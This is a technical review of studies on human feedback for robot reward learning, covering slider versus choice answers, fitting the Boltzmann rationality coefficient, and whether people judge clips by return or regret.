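| Condition | Log-likelihood | Fit of final trajectory |
|---|---|---|
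| Study 1: three answers, random questions | −51.2 (± 3.5) | 3.9 (± 0.2) |
| Study 1: slider, random questions | −36.2 (± 2.2) | 3.6 (± 0.3) |
| Study 1: slider, information gain | −29.7 (± 1.2) | 4.2 (± 0.2) |
| Study 2: three answers, information gain | −46.0 (± 3.1) | 4.2 (± 0.3) |
| Study 2: slider, information gain | −28.8 (± 1.3) | 4.5 (± 0.2) |

Slider answers predicted held-out answers much better than choices did in both studies (p < 0.001), but the final trajectories learned from them did not fit users' preferences significantly better. With random questions, the slider trajectories were rated slightly lower on average than those learned from choices. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough to find a good trajectory with ten questions of either kind.

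Participants found the slider harder to use than choosing among three answers, rating its ease at 3.8 against 4.5 in the first study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second (p < 0.01). They also did not find it significantly more expressive, which surprised the researchers, since expressiveness was the reason for having a slider. The comparison matched the formats on the number of questions, but not on time or effort.

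### How much the prediction scores prove

A program that gave all 21 slider positions equal probability would score −30.4 on ten answers, assuming natural logarithms. The slider with information gain scored only slightly better. It had little room to improve, because with a σ of 0.35 even a program given the person's reward function and α would average only about −27 on answers near the middle of the scale. The three-answer condition scored far worse than equal probabilities would have, so the program must have given very low probability to some of the positions people chose.

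The difference between the two formats in the first study may come from the program's estimates of α rather than its estimates of what people wanted from the robot. The slider condition had ten slider answers from which to learn each person's α, and the three-answer condition had none. Suppose someone rarely answers "about equal". The rounded model can fit this only with a low α, so the program predicts that this person will push the slider to the end for quite small gaps. If they stop at 0.4 when the program predicts 1, it gives that mark a probability of 2.6%. With the same reward function and the right α, the probability would be 11%. That ratio of about four, repeated over ten answers, would account for nearly all of the difference.

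Wilde and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that the test favoured the slider because it used only slider questions. They rescored the first study on three slider answers and three replies to three-option questions per person, using what the program had learned from seven questions. The slider still scored higher (p < 0.05). But half the answers in that test were still slider answers, and the paper gives only the combined score. Scoring the three-option replies alone would show whether the program had learned more about people's preferences from the slider or mainly learned how they use sliders.

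### How steadily people use a scale

Neither Fetch study repeated a question, so their results can't distinguish inconsistent answers from a poor model. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) did repeat its questions. In that study, 90 crowdworkers judged 100 three-second clips of a robot arm moving to press a button, then judged the same 100 clips again without being told they were repeats. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

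| Ratings that matched the second time | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0–10, exactly the same | 25.2% |
| 0–10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0–10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

The last row favors the scale less than it may seem to, because two random ratings from 0 to 10 fall within 2 points of each other only about 40% of the time, while two random good-or-bad ratings match half the time. If the changes in ratings came from Gaussian noise, they would correspond to a σ of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on the slider used by Wilde and colleagues. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for much of their 0.35, although the tasks differ and these workers rated single clips instead of comparing pairs.

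Some of the inconsistency was systematic. Yu and colleagues found a significant shift between sessions in the ratings of 27 of the 45 people who used the scale, compared with 15 of the 45 who answered good or bad. A model with one fixed α and noise centred on zero cannot represent such a shift. The researchers therefore wrote a filter that rescales each rating using statistics from that person's feedback. A robot trained on the filtered ratings did better than one trained on good-or-bad answers or on the raw ratings, so the scale's extra detail was useful once the ratings were rescaled.

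*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports similar inconsistency in three video games, where 50 evaluators gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play. *ResponseRank* (2025) addresses this problem for signals of preference strength, such as response time. It ranks comparisons by strength only within local groups, for example those from one annotator, so it doesn't depend on two people meaning the same thing by the same number.

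### Graded preferences in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent study to the Fetch experiments used a slider to judge robot demonstrations, not to learn a reward. Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations*, asked ten people to compare clips of a real robot arm on 11 tasks, using a scale from −100 to 100. One clip in each pair came from their method of copying human hand movements and the other from a person steering the robot by remote control. Their method won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that were not tied, which implies that about 13% were ties.

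That is a lot of ties for a slider with 201 positions. If a tie means a mark of exactly 0, the Gaussian model with a σ of 0.35 predicts one only about 1% of the time, even when the two clips are equally good. People seem either to treat the middle as a separate answer meaning "no preference" or to leave the slider where it started. A better model would give the middle its own probability, as the threshold model does for "about equal".

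In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons of real-robot behaviour. They scored each robot's progress on the task from 0 to 100 and also said which of the two they preferred, using whatever criteria they chose. Two robots that get equally far with a task should earn the same progress score, even if the evaluator prefers the one that moved more smoothly or carefully. Subtracting one score from the other may therefore be a poor substitute for asking evaluators which robot they prefer.

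Kharyal and colleagues trained robots on graded answers, but the answers were ratings of single clips rather than comparisons. Each of their eight participants chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12. They often gave different grades to clips with similar returns, which could reflect either taste or noise. The new learning method still did better than an earlier method for ratings on both tasks (p < 0.006), and participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The human study included no comparison questions, so its ratings can't be checked against comparisons from the same people.

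None of these studies repeated the test of a slider against three answers, so the evidence that a slider works better with people still comes only from the 2021 study's 32 participants. Forced choice remains in use. In *PAWS* (2026), ten labellers each made 50 comparisons on each of two robot-arm tasks and could not declare a tie. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to learn the strength of a preference without a scale. The labeller sees two pairs, says which is easier to tell apart, and gives a preference only for that pair. The labeller never has to choose within the harder pair, which is more likely to be a near tie.

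## Fitting the rationality coefficient to people's answers

Wilde and colleagues chose the noise level for their slider model based on pilot answers, but most work on forced choices assumes a value of β. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β improves what the robot learns.

### Calibration on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues measure β in a separate calibration phase. They show the person a reward function and ask for answers that follow it. They therefore know the difference in reward between the two trajectories in every comparison, which leaves β as the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula. They pick the β that makes the person's actual answers most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). The program keeps that value while it learns a different, unknown reward function from new answers.

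When every comparison has the same gap, the fit is easy to do by hand. The best β makes the predicted share of right answers equal the observed share, so

β = ln(right answers / wrong answers) / gap

Suppose someone compares 20 pairs of trajectories whose rewards differ by 1, and picks the higher-reward trajectory 16 times. The fitted β is ln(16/4) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the researchers multiply all the rewards by 10, the difference becomes 10 and β drops to 0.139, although the person is just as reliable. If the person picks the higher-reward trajectory all 20 times, a higher β always fits better, so the estimate is infinite.

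| Calibration answers | Fitted β | 95% range for β | Accuracy this implies at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 right, gap of 1 | 1.39 | 0.25 to 2.8 | 51% to 64% |
| Same answers, all rewards × 10 | 0.139 | 0.025 to 0.28 | 51% to 64% (the gap is now 2) |
| 20 of 20 right, gap of 1 | infinite | 1.6 or more | 58% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 right, gap of 5 | infinite | 0.32 or more | 52% to 100% |

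Someone who gets 20 easy comparisons right could be almost perfect on near ties or barely better than a coin flip.

Calibrating on near ties doesn't work well either, because people score close to 50% on them across a wide range of β. The most informative gap is one at which the person is right about 92% of the time. For someone with a β of 1.39, that gap is about 1.7, and it would take roughly 470 comparisons at a gap of 0.2 to match the precision of 20 comparisons at 1.7. Even those 20 leave a standard error of about a third of β. In practice, using a fitted β for near ties means extrapolating from easier pairs, which is accurate only to the extent that people's choices follow the Boltzmann curve.

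One careless answer can also distort the fit. Suppose the person who got 16 of 20 comparisons right at a gap of 1 also answers 20 at a gap of 5. If all of those are right, the combined estimate of β is 1.41. If the person presses the wrong button once, the estimate falls to 0.73, and the predicted accuracy at a gap of 1 falls from 80% to 67%, although the person got 80% of those right. The slip has so much influence because its probability under the Boltzmann model is only about one in 1,150 when β is 1.41. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a fixed error rate as an alternative. Adding a small fixed chance of a random answer to the Boltzmann model would account for the slip and leave β near 1.4.

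### Seven people in a grid world

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58. Participants moved through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and each reward function set the reward for stepping on each of four colours. Reaching the goal in the corner earned another 250 points, and a path could last at most 25 steps. For each of five reward functions, participants gave five demonstrations using the arrow keys and answered five comparisons.

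The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations harder. The grid ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. The comparisons had no time limit. Participants saw both paths, the reward for each colour and the number of steps each path spent on each colour, so they could calculate the right answer. The comparisons are therefore a poor guide to how reliably people judge robot videos, where they aren't given these counts.

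The researchers held out one reward function at a time. They fitted β to the participant's 20 answers for the other four, then used that β to learn the held-out reward from its five answers. They compared the result with that of the same procedure at β = 1. They measured normalised regret, which is 0 when a robot trained on the learned reward does as well as possible and 1 when it does no better than random.

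Fitting β reduced regret when the program learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost optimally. The clearest benefit came when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since the program can use the fitted β to tell which kind is more reliable for that person. These p-values may be too small, because each participant supplied five of the 35 trials and the tests may have treated the trials as independent, as the paper's error bars do.

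Ghosal and colleagues do not report the fitted values or explain what they did if a participant made no mistakes in 20 comparisons, which must have been a real possibility with answers this good. The best-fitting β would then be infinite. The usual remedies are to set an upper limit on β or use a prior that makes very large values less likely. With an exponential prior whose mean is 1, 20 right answers out of 20 at a gap of 1 give a β of 2.94. With a mean of 10, they give 5.29. The data show only that β is large, so the estimate depends on the choice of prior.

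The 250-point bonus could cause the opposite problem. The paper scales the vector of four colour rewards to length 1, so the tiles alone can separate two paths by at most about 35 points. If only one path reaches the goal, the gap is at least 215. Suppose a participant gets 19 comparisons right at a gap of 5 and one wrong at a gap of 215. The best-fitting β is zero, and the program would treat that person's later comparisons as coin flips. The paper doesn't report how many pairs included a path that missed the goal.

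In simulations, the researchers knew the true β, so they could check the fit. They report a mean error of 0.06 for comparisons but not the true β values they used. If each fit used 20 answers, as in their main simulations, an error that small would be surprising unless the true β was about 0.2 or lower.

### Why too high a β does more harm than too low

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. The plate-reaching example shows why. Suppose the person's ideal speed is 8 metres per second, their true β is 1, and the robot asks them to choose between 4 and 6. They choose 6, the better option, 88% of the time. The table shows how well a program with the right reward function but the wrong β would predict their answers. The last column gives the average surprise per answer in bits, where lower is better.

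| Assumed β | Predicted chance of a right answer | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.81 |
| 1 (the true value) | 88% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1.72 |

Assuming a β five times too low adds 0.28 bits of log loss per answer, while assuming one five times too high adds 1.19. When β is too high, the program rates people's mistakes as so unlikely that it predicts their answers worse than if it gave both options equal probability. If it is also learning the reward function, it fits these mistakes by moving its estimate away from the true reward function.

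The paper supports its advice with three propositions. The first is that if the person never errs, the true reward is among those that fit best, whatever β the program assumes. The second is that the program grows more confident as the assumed β rises, though the proof only compares β = 0 with the limit as β becomes infinite. The third is the exponential penalty on the true reward after a mistake.

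The first proposition is false as stated. Someone whose ideal speed is 5.5 correctly prefers 6 to 4, by a gap of 1. A program that assumes β = 1 gives that answer a 73% chance if the ideal is 5.5 but 88% if it is 8, so the answer fits an ideal of 8 better. The proof shows that the person's choice is the best one under the true reward, but it needed to show that no other reward makes the choice more probable. Still, a correct answer always has at least a 50% chance under the true reward, so it can never count heavily against that reward. This makes low values of β safer, but they still have drawbacks.

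In the simulations, assuming too low a β barely changed regret, but it put the learned reward values further from the true ones. That error may not matter for a robot that only has to find the best path, but it matters for one that has to predict how a person would compare two mediocre paths.

A low β can also lead the program to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons, 0.1 for demonstrations and 1 for emergency stops. A program that assumed a β of 1 for all three underrated the comparisons and overrated the demonstrations. Using the correct β to choose what to ask for helped more than using it to interpret the answers.

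A well-fitted β doesn't remove systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted about future rewards and gave too much weight to intense moments. Fitting β to these simulated people's demonstrations cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a program that knew the exact biases. Fitting β didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Lowering β makes the program learn more slowly from a consistent error, but enough such answers will still mislead it.

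All of this advice applies only when the reward scale is fixed. Otherwise, a neural network can compensate for a β that is too low by learning larger rewards.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

Suppose a program learns from many comparisons how much someone cares about smoothness and speed. The best it can find for each feature is the product of β and the weight. Say the products are 3 for smoothness and 1 for speed. The program can split them in any of these ways:

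| Rule for the scale | Smoothness weight | Speed weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix β at 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weight vector has length 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.16 |

All three rows predict the same answers to every possible question, so more comparisons can't show which is right. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore be indistinguishable from a careful person with mild ones.

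Normalisation fixes the scale of the weights by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns the personalisation of AI models, uses the second rule with weights that can't be negative. It shows that β and the weights then each have a single solution, provided the options differ in enough ways to reveal the effect of every feature. If the trajectories being compared never differ in speed, the program can't work out the weight on speed from the answers, and without that weight it can't compute β either. Even when studies share a rule, their values of β aren't comparable if they measure different features. Recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second also changes β, because the weights change and have to be normalised again.

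Calibration needs no convention for the reward's scale, because the researchers assign people a reward whose size they know. But it assumes that people are as consistent about their own wishes as about the assigned reward. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest fitting β without calibration, by averaging over the reward functions the person might have. The prior over those functions then determines the scale.

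Payments can also be used to separate β from the cost parameter. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between allocations that have a personal cost and come with a payment. Their choices at first reveal only the product of β and the cost parameter. The planner then asks about two allocations with different payments and uses the known difference to estimate β separately. For example, if an extra dollar on one of two equally good options raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%, β is 1 per dollar. Comparing two people's β this way still assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both.

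Other methods rely on prior knowledge of the preferences. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function and the size of their errors together, using structural information about the preferences. *Relatively Rational* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Santos-Rodriguez, 2024) shows that if several people share the same utilities, their choices determine the ratios between their β values without any calibration. If one person picks the better option 88% of the time and another 73% on the same pair, the first has twice the β of the second, whatever the difference in utility between the options. But robot users may want different things, and then a low ratio could simply mean that someone disagrees with the group.

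### Values from other human studies

Few studies print a β fitted to people's comparisons of trajectories, though Basu and colleagues do for their driving pilot.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a known reward and collected far more answers. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. In the first experiment, the three groups had 39, 43 and 42 people after exclusions, and each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers left out "can't tell" answers, multiplied the reward by each number on a fixed list, and kept the multiplier that best fitted the answers. This multiplier is equivalent to β, and its estimate can't be infinite because it can't exceed the largest number on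 the list.

The best values appear only in plots, but the researchers chose the list to cover the values that fitted relatively well. By the formula in the paper, the list's positive entries run from 0.01 to about 0.10, although the text gives a range that reaches about 1. If the formula is right, the usual assumption of β = 1 would be at least ten times too high for this game.

A β of 0.10 predicts 99% accuracy when two paths differ by 50 points but only 52% when they differ by a single coin, even though a careful person could count the coins. When a few pairs differ by 50 points and others by one, mistakes on the large gaps can lower the fitted β and make the model predict near-chance accuracy on the small ones.

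The slider in Wilde and colleagues' pilot has a defined scale, so its noise can be converted to a rough β. A σ of 0.35 corresponds to a β of about 4.9 divided by the product of α and the largest possible gap. In the posture study, 80% accuracy at the smallest gaps gives a rough β of 9.8, if those answers came mainly from pairs 0.14 apart. Treating the undecided answers as random guesses lowers the accuracy to 62% and β to 3.5.

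Multiplying each β by the largest gap in its study removes the units:

| Study | People | β | Reward scale | β × largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, comparison only | a few | 1.6 | own driving reward | unknown |
| Basu and colleagues, with a feature named | a few | 5.65 | own driving reward | unknown |
| Wilde and colleagues, converted, α = 0.5 | 3 | 9.7 | largest gap set to 1 | 9.7 |
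| Posture study, undecided answers left out | 5 | 9.8 | largest gap 0.57 | 5.5 |
| Posture study, undecided answers as guesses | 5 | 3.5 | largest gap 0.57 | 2.0 |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, range searched | 124 | 0.01–0.10 | game points, largest gap roughly 50 | 0.5–5 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 7 | not reported | colour rewards of length 1, plus 250 for the goal | unknown |

The β values for the posture study and the delivery game differ by a factor of at least 35, mostly because they use different units. The last column is still only a rough guide, because one unusually bad trajectory can make the largest gap much larger. The two posture rows also show that β can change almost threefold depending only on how "can't decide" answers are treated.

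Prediction error is another way to measure noise without depending on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fitted a reward scale to 1,812 human preferences and tested it on held-out answers. With preferences based on return, the average loss was 0.62, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip, which means the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54%. The loss does depend on how many of the pairs were near ties.

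### Coefficients that vary by person or by question

Fitting a single β to everyone hides differences between people. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) fitted a separate logistic curve to each participant in a pilot study. Participants chose between ways for a robot to assist them, at different levels of risk, so the results do not carry over directly to trajectory comparisons. Some participants' choices shifted gradually as the probability changed, while another participant switched almost at once. Two participants chose the same option in every trial, and the researchers could not get a stable fit for either. The same problem arises when someone answers every calibration question correctly.

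Reliability can also depend on the question. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) makes β a function of both the teacher and the pair of trajectories, since someone may judge one kind of behaviour better than another. The learning program doesn't know this function and has to learn which teacher to ask about which trajectories. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each teacher a different β but assumes the program already knows each value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer models in which β changes with the type of context or with the annotator's characteristics. Fitting a separate β for each person and kind of question would require far more calibration answers, since 20 are barely enough to fit a single β.

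Two methods from 2026 avoid this by setting β instead of fitting it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that an answer reflects a cognitive bias, and lowers β towards 0 as that probability rises. The tests used simulated labels for written answers, and three quarters of the labels were biased by default, so the β values are weights for suspect data, not measurements of people.

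*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the motion of a robot arm carrying coffee. When the robot tells the person to concentrate on the distance to a laptop, for example, the program sets β to zero for every other feature, which assumes the person ignores them. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to concentrate on improved the learned reward (p < 0.001) and made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). But one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. For people like them, a β of exactly zero on the other features is probably wrong.

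The simulations for the same paper showed the scale problem. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1. When only one feature needed attention, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because each answer about that feature allowed its weight to grow, and the cap then forced down the weights on features the robot had already learned correctly.

The human study could have measured β directly, because participants knew the task's objectives and saw examples of good behaviour, and the researchers had a reward function to score the answers against. The 12 participants each answered 10 questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, giving 960 answers in total. Comparing the fits with and without an explanation would show whether people ignored the other features or only gave them less weight.

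## Whether people compare return or regret

The Boltzmann formula takes a number for each option, and most studies that show people short clips use the clip's return. That choice determines which questions count as near ties. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes, and two three-step clips both begin 10 steps from its destination. The robot walks towards the destination in one and away from it in the other. Both clips have a return of −3, so the model predicts that people will pick each one half of the time, whatever their β. But most people would presumably pick the clip in which the robot gets closer.

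### Two ways to score a clip

Researchers call the return of a clip its partial return, because it leaves out everything that happens before and after. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

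regret = V(start) − (return + V(end))

where V is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position. For the two clips above, the numbers are:

| | Walks towards the destination | Walks away |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | −10 | −10 |
| Return | −3 | −3 |
| V(end) | −7 | −13 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The regret model keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces each trajectory's return with its negative regret. With β = 1, it predicts that people will choose the robot walking towards the destination 99.8% of the time, whereas the return model predicts 50% because the two trajectories have the same return.

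Two clips can also have the same regret but different returns. Suppose that reaching the destination earns 50 points. A clip in which the robot arrives on its third step has a return of 47, while a clip in which it walks straight towards a distant destination has a return of −3. The return model therefore predicts a clear preference for the first clip. Both robots behaved perfectly, so both regrets are 0 and the regret model predicts that people will choose each clip 50% of the time.

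If researchers assume the wrong model, a consistent person can look careless. Adding a coin worth one point to the path that leads away from the destination gives the robot walking away the higher return, −2 against −3. Someone who judges by regret without error will still choose the other robot, which counts as an error if the match rate is based on return. If half the pairs in a study were like this one, and the two models agreed on the other half, this person's match rate would be 50%. If the gap in return were also the same size in every pair, the best-fitting β would be zero.

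The two models agree when people compare whole trajectories that start in the same place and run to the end of the task, because V(start) is then the same for both trajectories and no reward remains afterward.

### What 50 people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used, in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The van lost one point for a normal move, two for a move on brick, one for a roadblock, and 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Coins and the destination also carried points. The researchers taught participants these values as amounts of money and let them drive the van before asking for any comparisons.

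Participants then compared pairs of three-move clips by choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each clip and left out "can't tell". They recruited 143 people online, then removed 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

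The return model, as already mentioned, was only slightly better than a coin flip at predicting held-out answers. Regret did better, and a fitted mixture did best:

| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret improved on the coin flip by about 1.6 times as much as return did. In a more direct test, the researchers looked at pairs with the same gap in return. The change in V during each clip still affected people's choices, with correlations of at least 0.3 at the two gaps that had enough data. This is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it.

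The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. With few such pairs, the models would make similar predictions. The losses also make people look noisier than they were. Any of these models has a loss of at least 0.69 on a "same" answer, even if it predicts exactly 50%. If a fifth of the answers were "same", a perfect model would still have an average loss of 0.14.

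The regret model adds the return and V(end) and subtracts V(start), giving all three terms equal weight. The fitted mixture gives each term its own weight, and these were −0.18 for V(start), 0.34 for the return and 0.32 for V(end). People therefore adjusted for a clip's starting position only about half as much as the regret model requires.

These weights give a more realistic prediction for the robots walking towards and away from the destination. The end positions differ by 6 points, so the mixture predicts that people will choose the better clip 87% of the time, not 99.8%. If both robots walk straight towards the destination but one is 10 steps closer throughout, their returns are equal and so are their regrets. The mixture still predicts that people will choose the closer robot 80% of the time. Labellers in *STAIR* similarly tended to prefer clips from later in a task.

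Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to each model, but this did not improve any of the predictions. They had already removed everyone who chose to hit a sheep, which is the kind of slip this addition is meant to capture, so the result doesn't show that slips are rare among people in general.

### Changing the way people answer

Instead of looking for a model that fits people better, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model. They tested three methods:

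- In the PRIVILEGED experiment, they displayed each clip's return or regret during the comparisons, without telling participants to use it.
- In the TRAINED experiment, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them 18 practice comparisons, 12 of them with feedback. The question in the main task then asked about that quantity.
- In the QUESTION experiment, they changed only the wording. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" One group was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage comparison by return, and another which path reflected "better decision-making", to encourage comparison by regret.

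A follow-up to the TRAINED experiment taught the rule in the delivery game and then tested participants in a space game with different rewards. The next table shows the share of answers that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Experiment | People per group | Agreement with return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIVILEGED | 39–43 in the main round | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
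| TRAINED | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| TRAINED, tested in another game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| QUESTION | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, answers agreed with regret more often than with return, which supports the earlier study. The margin depends partly on how the researchers scored ties. Any three moves on ordinary road lose three points, so many pairs probably had equal returns.

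Steering people towards return worked every time, and even the change of wording raised agreement by 10 points. Steering them towards regret had less effect, perhaps because many already judged by regret, and in the follow-up it had no measurable effect on agreement. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and felt less able to work out the quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired participants.

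People in the PRIVILEGED experiment used the displayed number without being asked to, which strengthens the concern about the score display in *Residual Reward Models*.

### How solid the differences are

The groups in the PRIVILEGED experiment judged different mixes of pairs. A second round of data collection added pairs in which one clip ended early, and these accounted for 46% of the answers in the return group, 41% in the regret group and 21% in the control group. If such pairs are easier, the steered groups had an advantage. This can't explain the whole effect, because even if the control group had agreed with the rule on every such pair, giving it the same mix as the steered groups would have raised its agreement only to 65% for return and 67% for regret.

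In the TRAINED and QUESTION experiments, every group judged the same 500 or 450 pairs, which makes the comparison fairer. However, each group had only nine or ten people. This is a weakness because the statistical tests treat each answer as separate evidence, while one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Three participants who answered at random could lower a group's agreement from 75% to about 68%, which is roughly the difference that regret training made. The 22-point difference for return training is much harder to explain this way.

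Training may also have improved people's understanding of the game. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group for failing checks of comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone they kept had passed the checks. They add that if one group had understood the rewards better, its answers would have fitted both models best. Instead, answers from the group trained on return fitted the return model best, and answers from the group trained on regret fitted the regret model best.

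This shows that the particular rule mattered, but understanding may have contributed too. People trained on regret also gave answers that fitted the return model better than the control group's did, which would be expected if they had learned the rewards better or paid more attention.

### What this means for noise

Some disagreement with a reward function comes from using the wrong model of how people compare trajectories. In the control group of the TRAINED experiment, 46% of answers disagreed with return, but only 31% disagreed with regret. Both figures come from the same answers, so carelessness can't explain the 15-point difference. Tiredness, slips and differences in taste may explain some of the remaining 31%, and errors in the regret model may also explain some of it.

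Instructions can also change how often people say they are undecided. In the TRAINED experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times out of 500, while people trained on regret did so 9 times and people trained on return 3 times. One or two hesitant participants could have produced much of this difference. Still, a clear rule plausibly makes choosing easier, because people no longer have to decide what "better" means before comparing the clips.

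A β fitted after such training therefore describes a person who has been given particular instructions. The same person might appear less reliable when answering a vaguer question, even if they saw what the robots did just as well.

### Whether steering distorts what people want

Teaching people how to answer could replace their own judgement with the researchers' rule. Participants in the return group were asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. Their answers averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), while participants trained on regret averaged 6.3 for the rule they were taught. Many people in the return group were apparently giving answers they did not fully believe.

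Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. In the coin example, someone can want the robot to reach its destination and still correctly report that the robot walking away collected more points. That answer leads to a wrong inference only if the program treats it as a comparison of something other than points collected.

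This reply is reasonable when people know what they want and the program uses the same rule. The researchers assigned the rewards, so the experiments can't show whether steering people would change what they themselves want. A person who dislikes clumsy movement may not score each step, so an instruction to compare returns could lead them to invent scores.

An unsteered answer isn't necessarily more genuine, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position* that people construct preferences as they answer and often interpret identical questions differently. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" may therefore each choose their own rule. A more specific question makes the rule explicit, but the researcher has to be sure the rule is right.

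A learned reward can be checked in practice by whether it leads to good behaviour. In the TRAINED experiment, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often from answers steered towards regret than from the control group's answers. Rewards learned with the return model from answers steered towards return led to poor driving, even though those answers fitted the model much better than the control group's did.

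Comparing the returns of equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. If every step earns two more points, both clips gain the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. But a step that used to lose one point now earns one, so the best plan is to avoid the destination and keep driving forever. Reducing the noise in people's answers doesn't solve this, because even perfectly accurate comparisons between equally long clips can't rule it out. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, the return model learned good behaviour more often.

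### From a grid to robot videos

Regret was unusually easy to study in the delivery game because the researchers could calculate the best possible score from every square and participants knew what each object was worth. Neither is usually true when someone watches a robot arm or a walking robot, so researchers could rarely display the regret or train people to calculate it.

People can still care about how a clip ends. Knox and colleagues give an example in which one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. A walking robot could also run fast for 1.5 seconds and be about to fall in the last frame. Labellers who marked it down for that would disagree with the simulator's return, which *CLARIFY* used to score answers and many scripted teachers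 use to generate them. This may explain some of the apparent errors at small gaps in return.

The regret model assumes that viewers know what optimal behaviour looks like, but with robots they may not. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise this objection in *SP3O* and suggest that people instead imagine how the robot they are watching would carry on. Their model adds the reward within the clip to a rough estimate of what the robot would earn later if it kept behaving the same way. In the example at the start of this section, a viewer who expected the second robot to keep walking away would see an even larger difference than the regret model predicts.

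Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, also add expected future reward to the reward in the clip, but they let that expectation depend on the person's beliefs. They show that a program can infer the person's goals whatever those beliefs are. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that beliefs about the robot's abilities matter too. Two people who want the same thing may appear to contradict each other when they judge a clip if only one of them thinks the robot can recover from a stumble.

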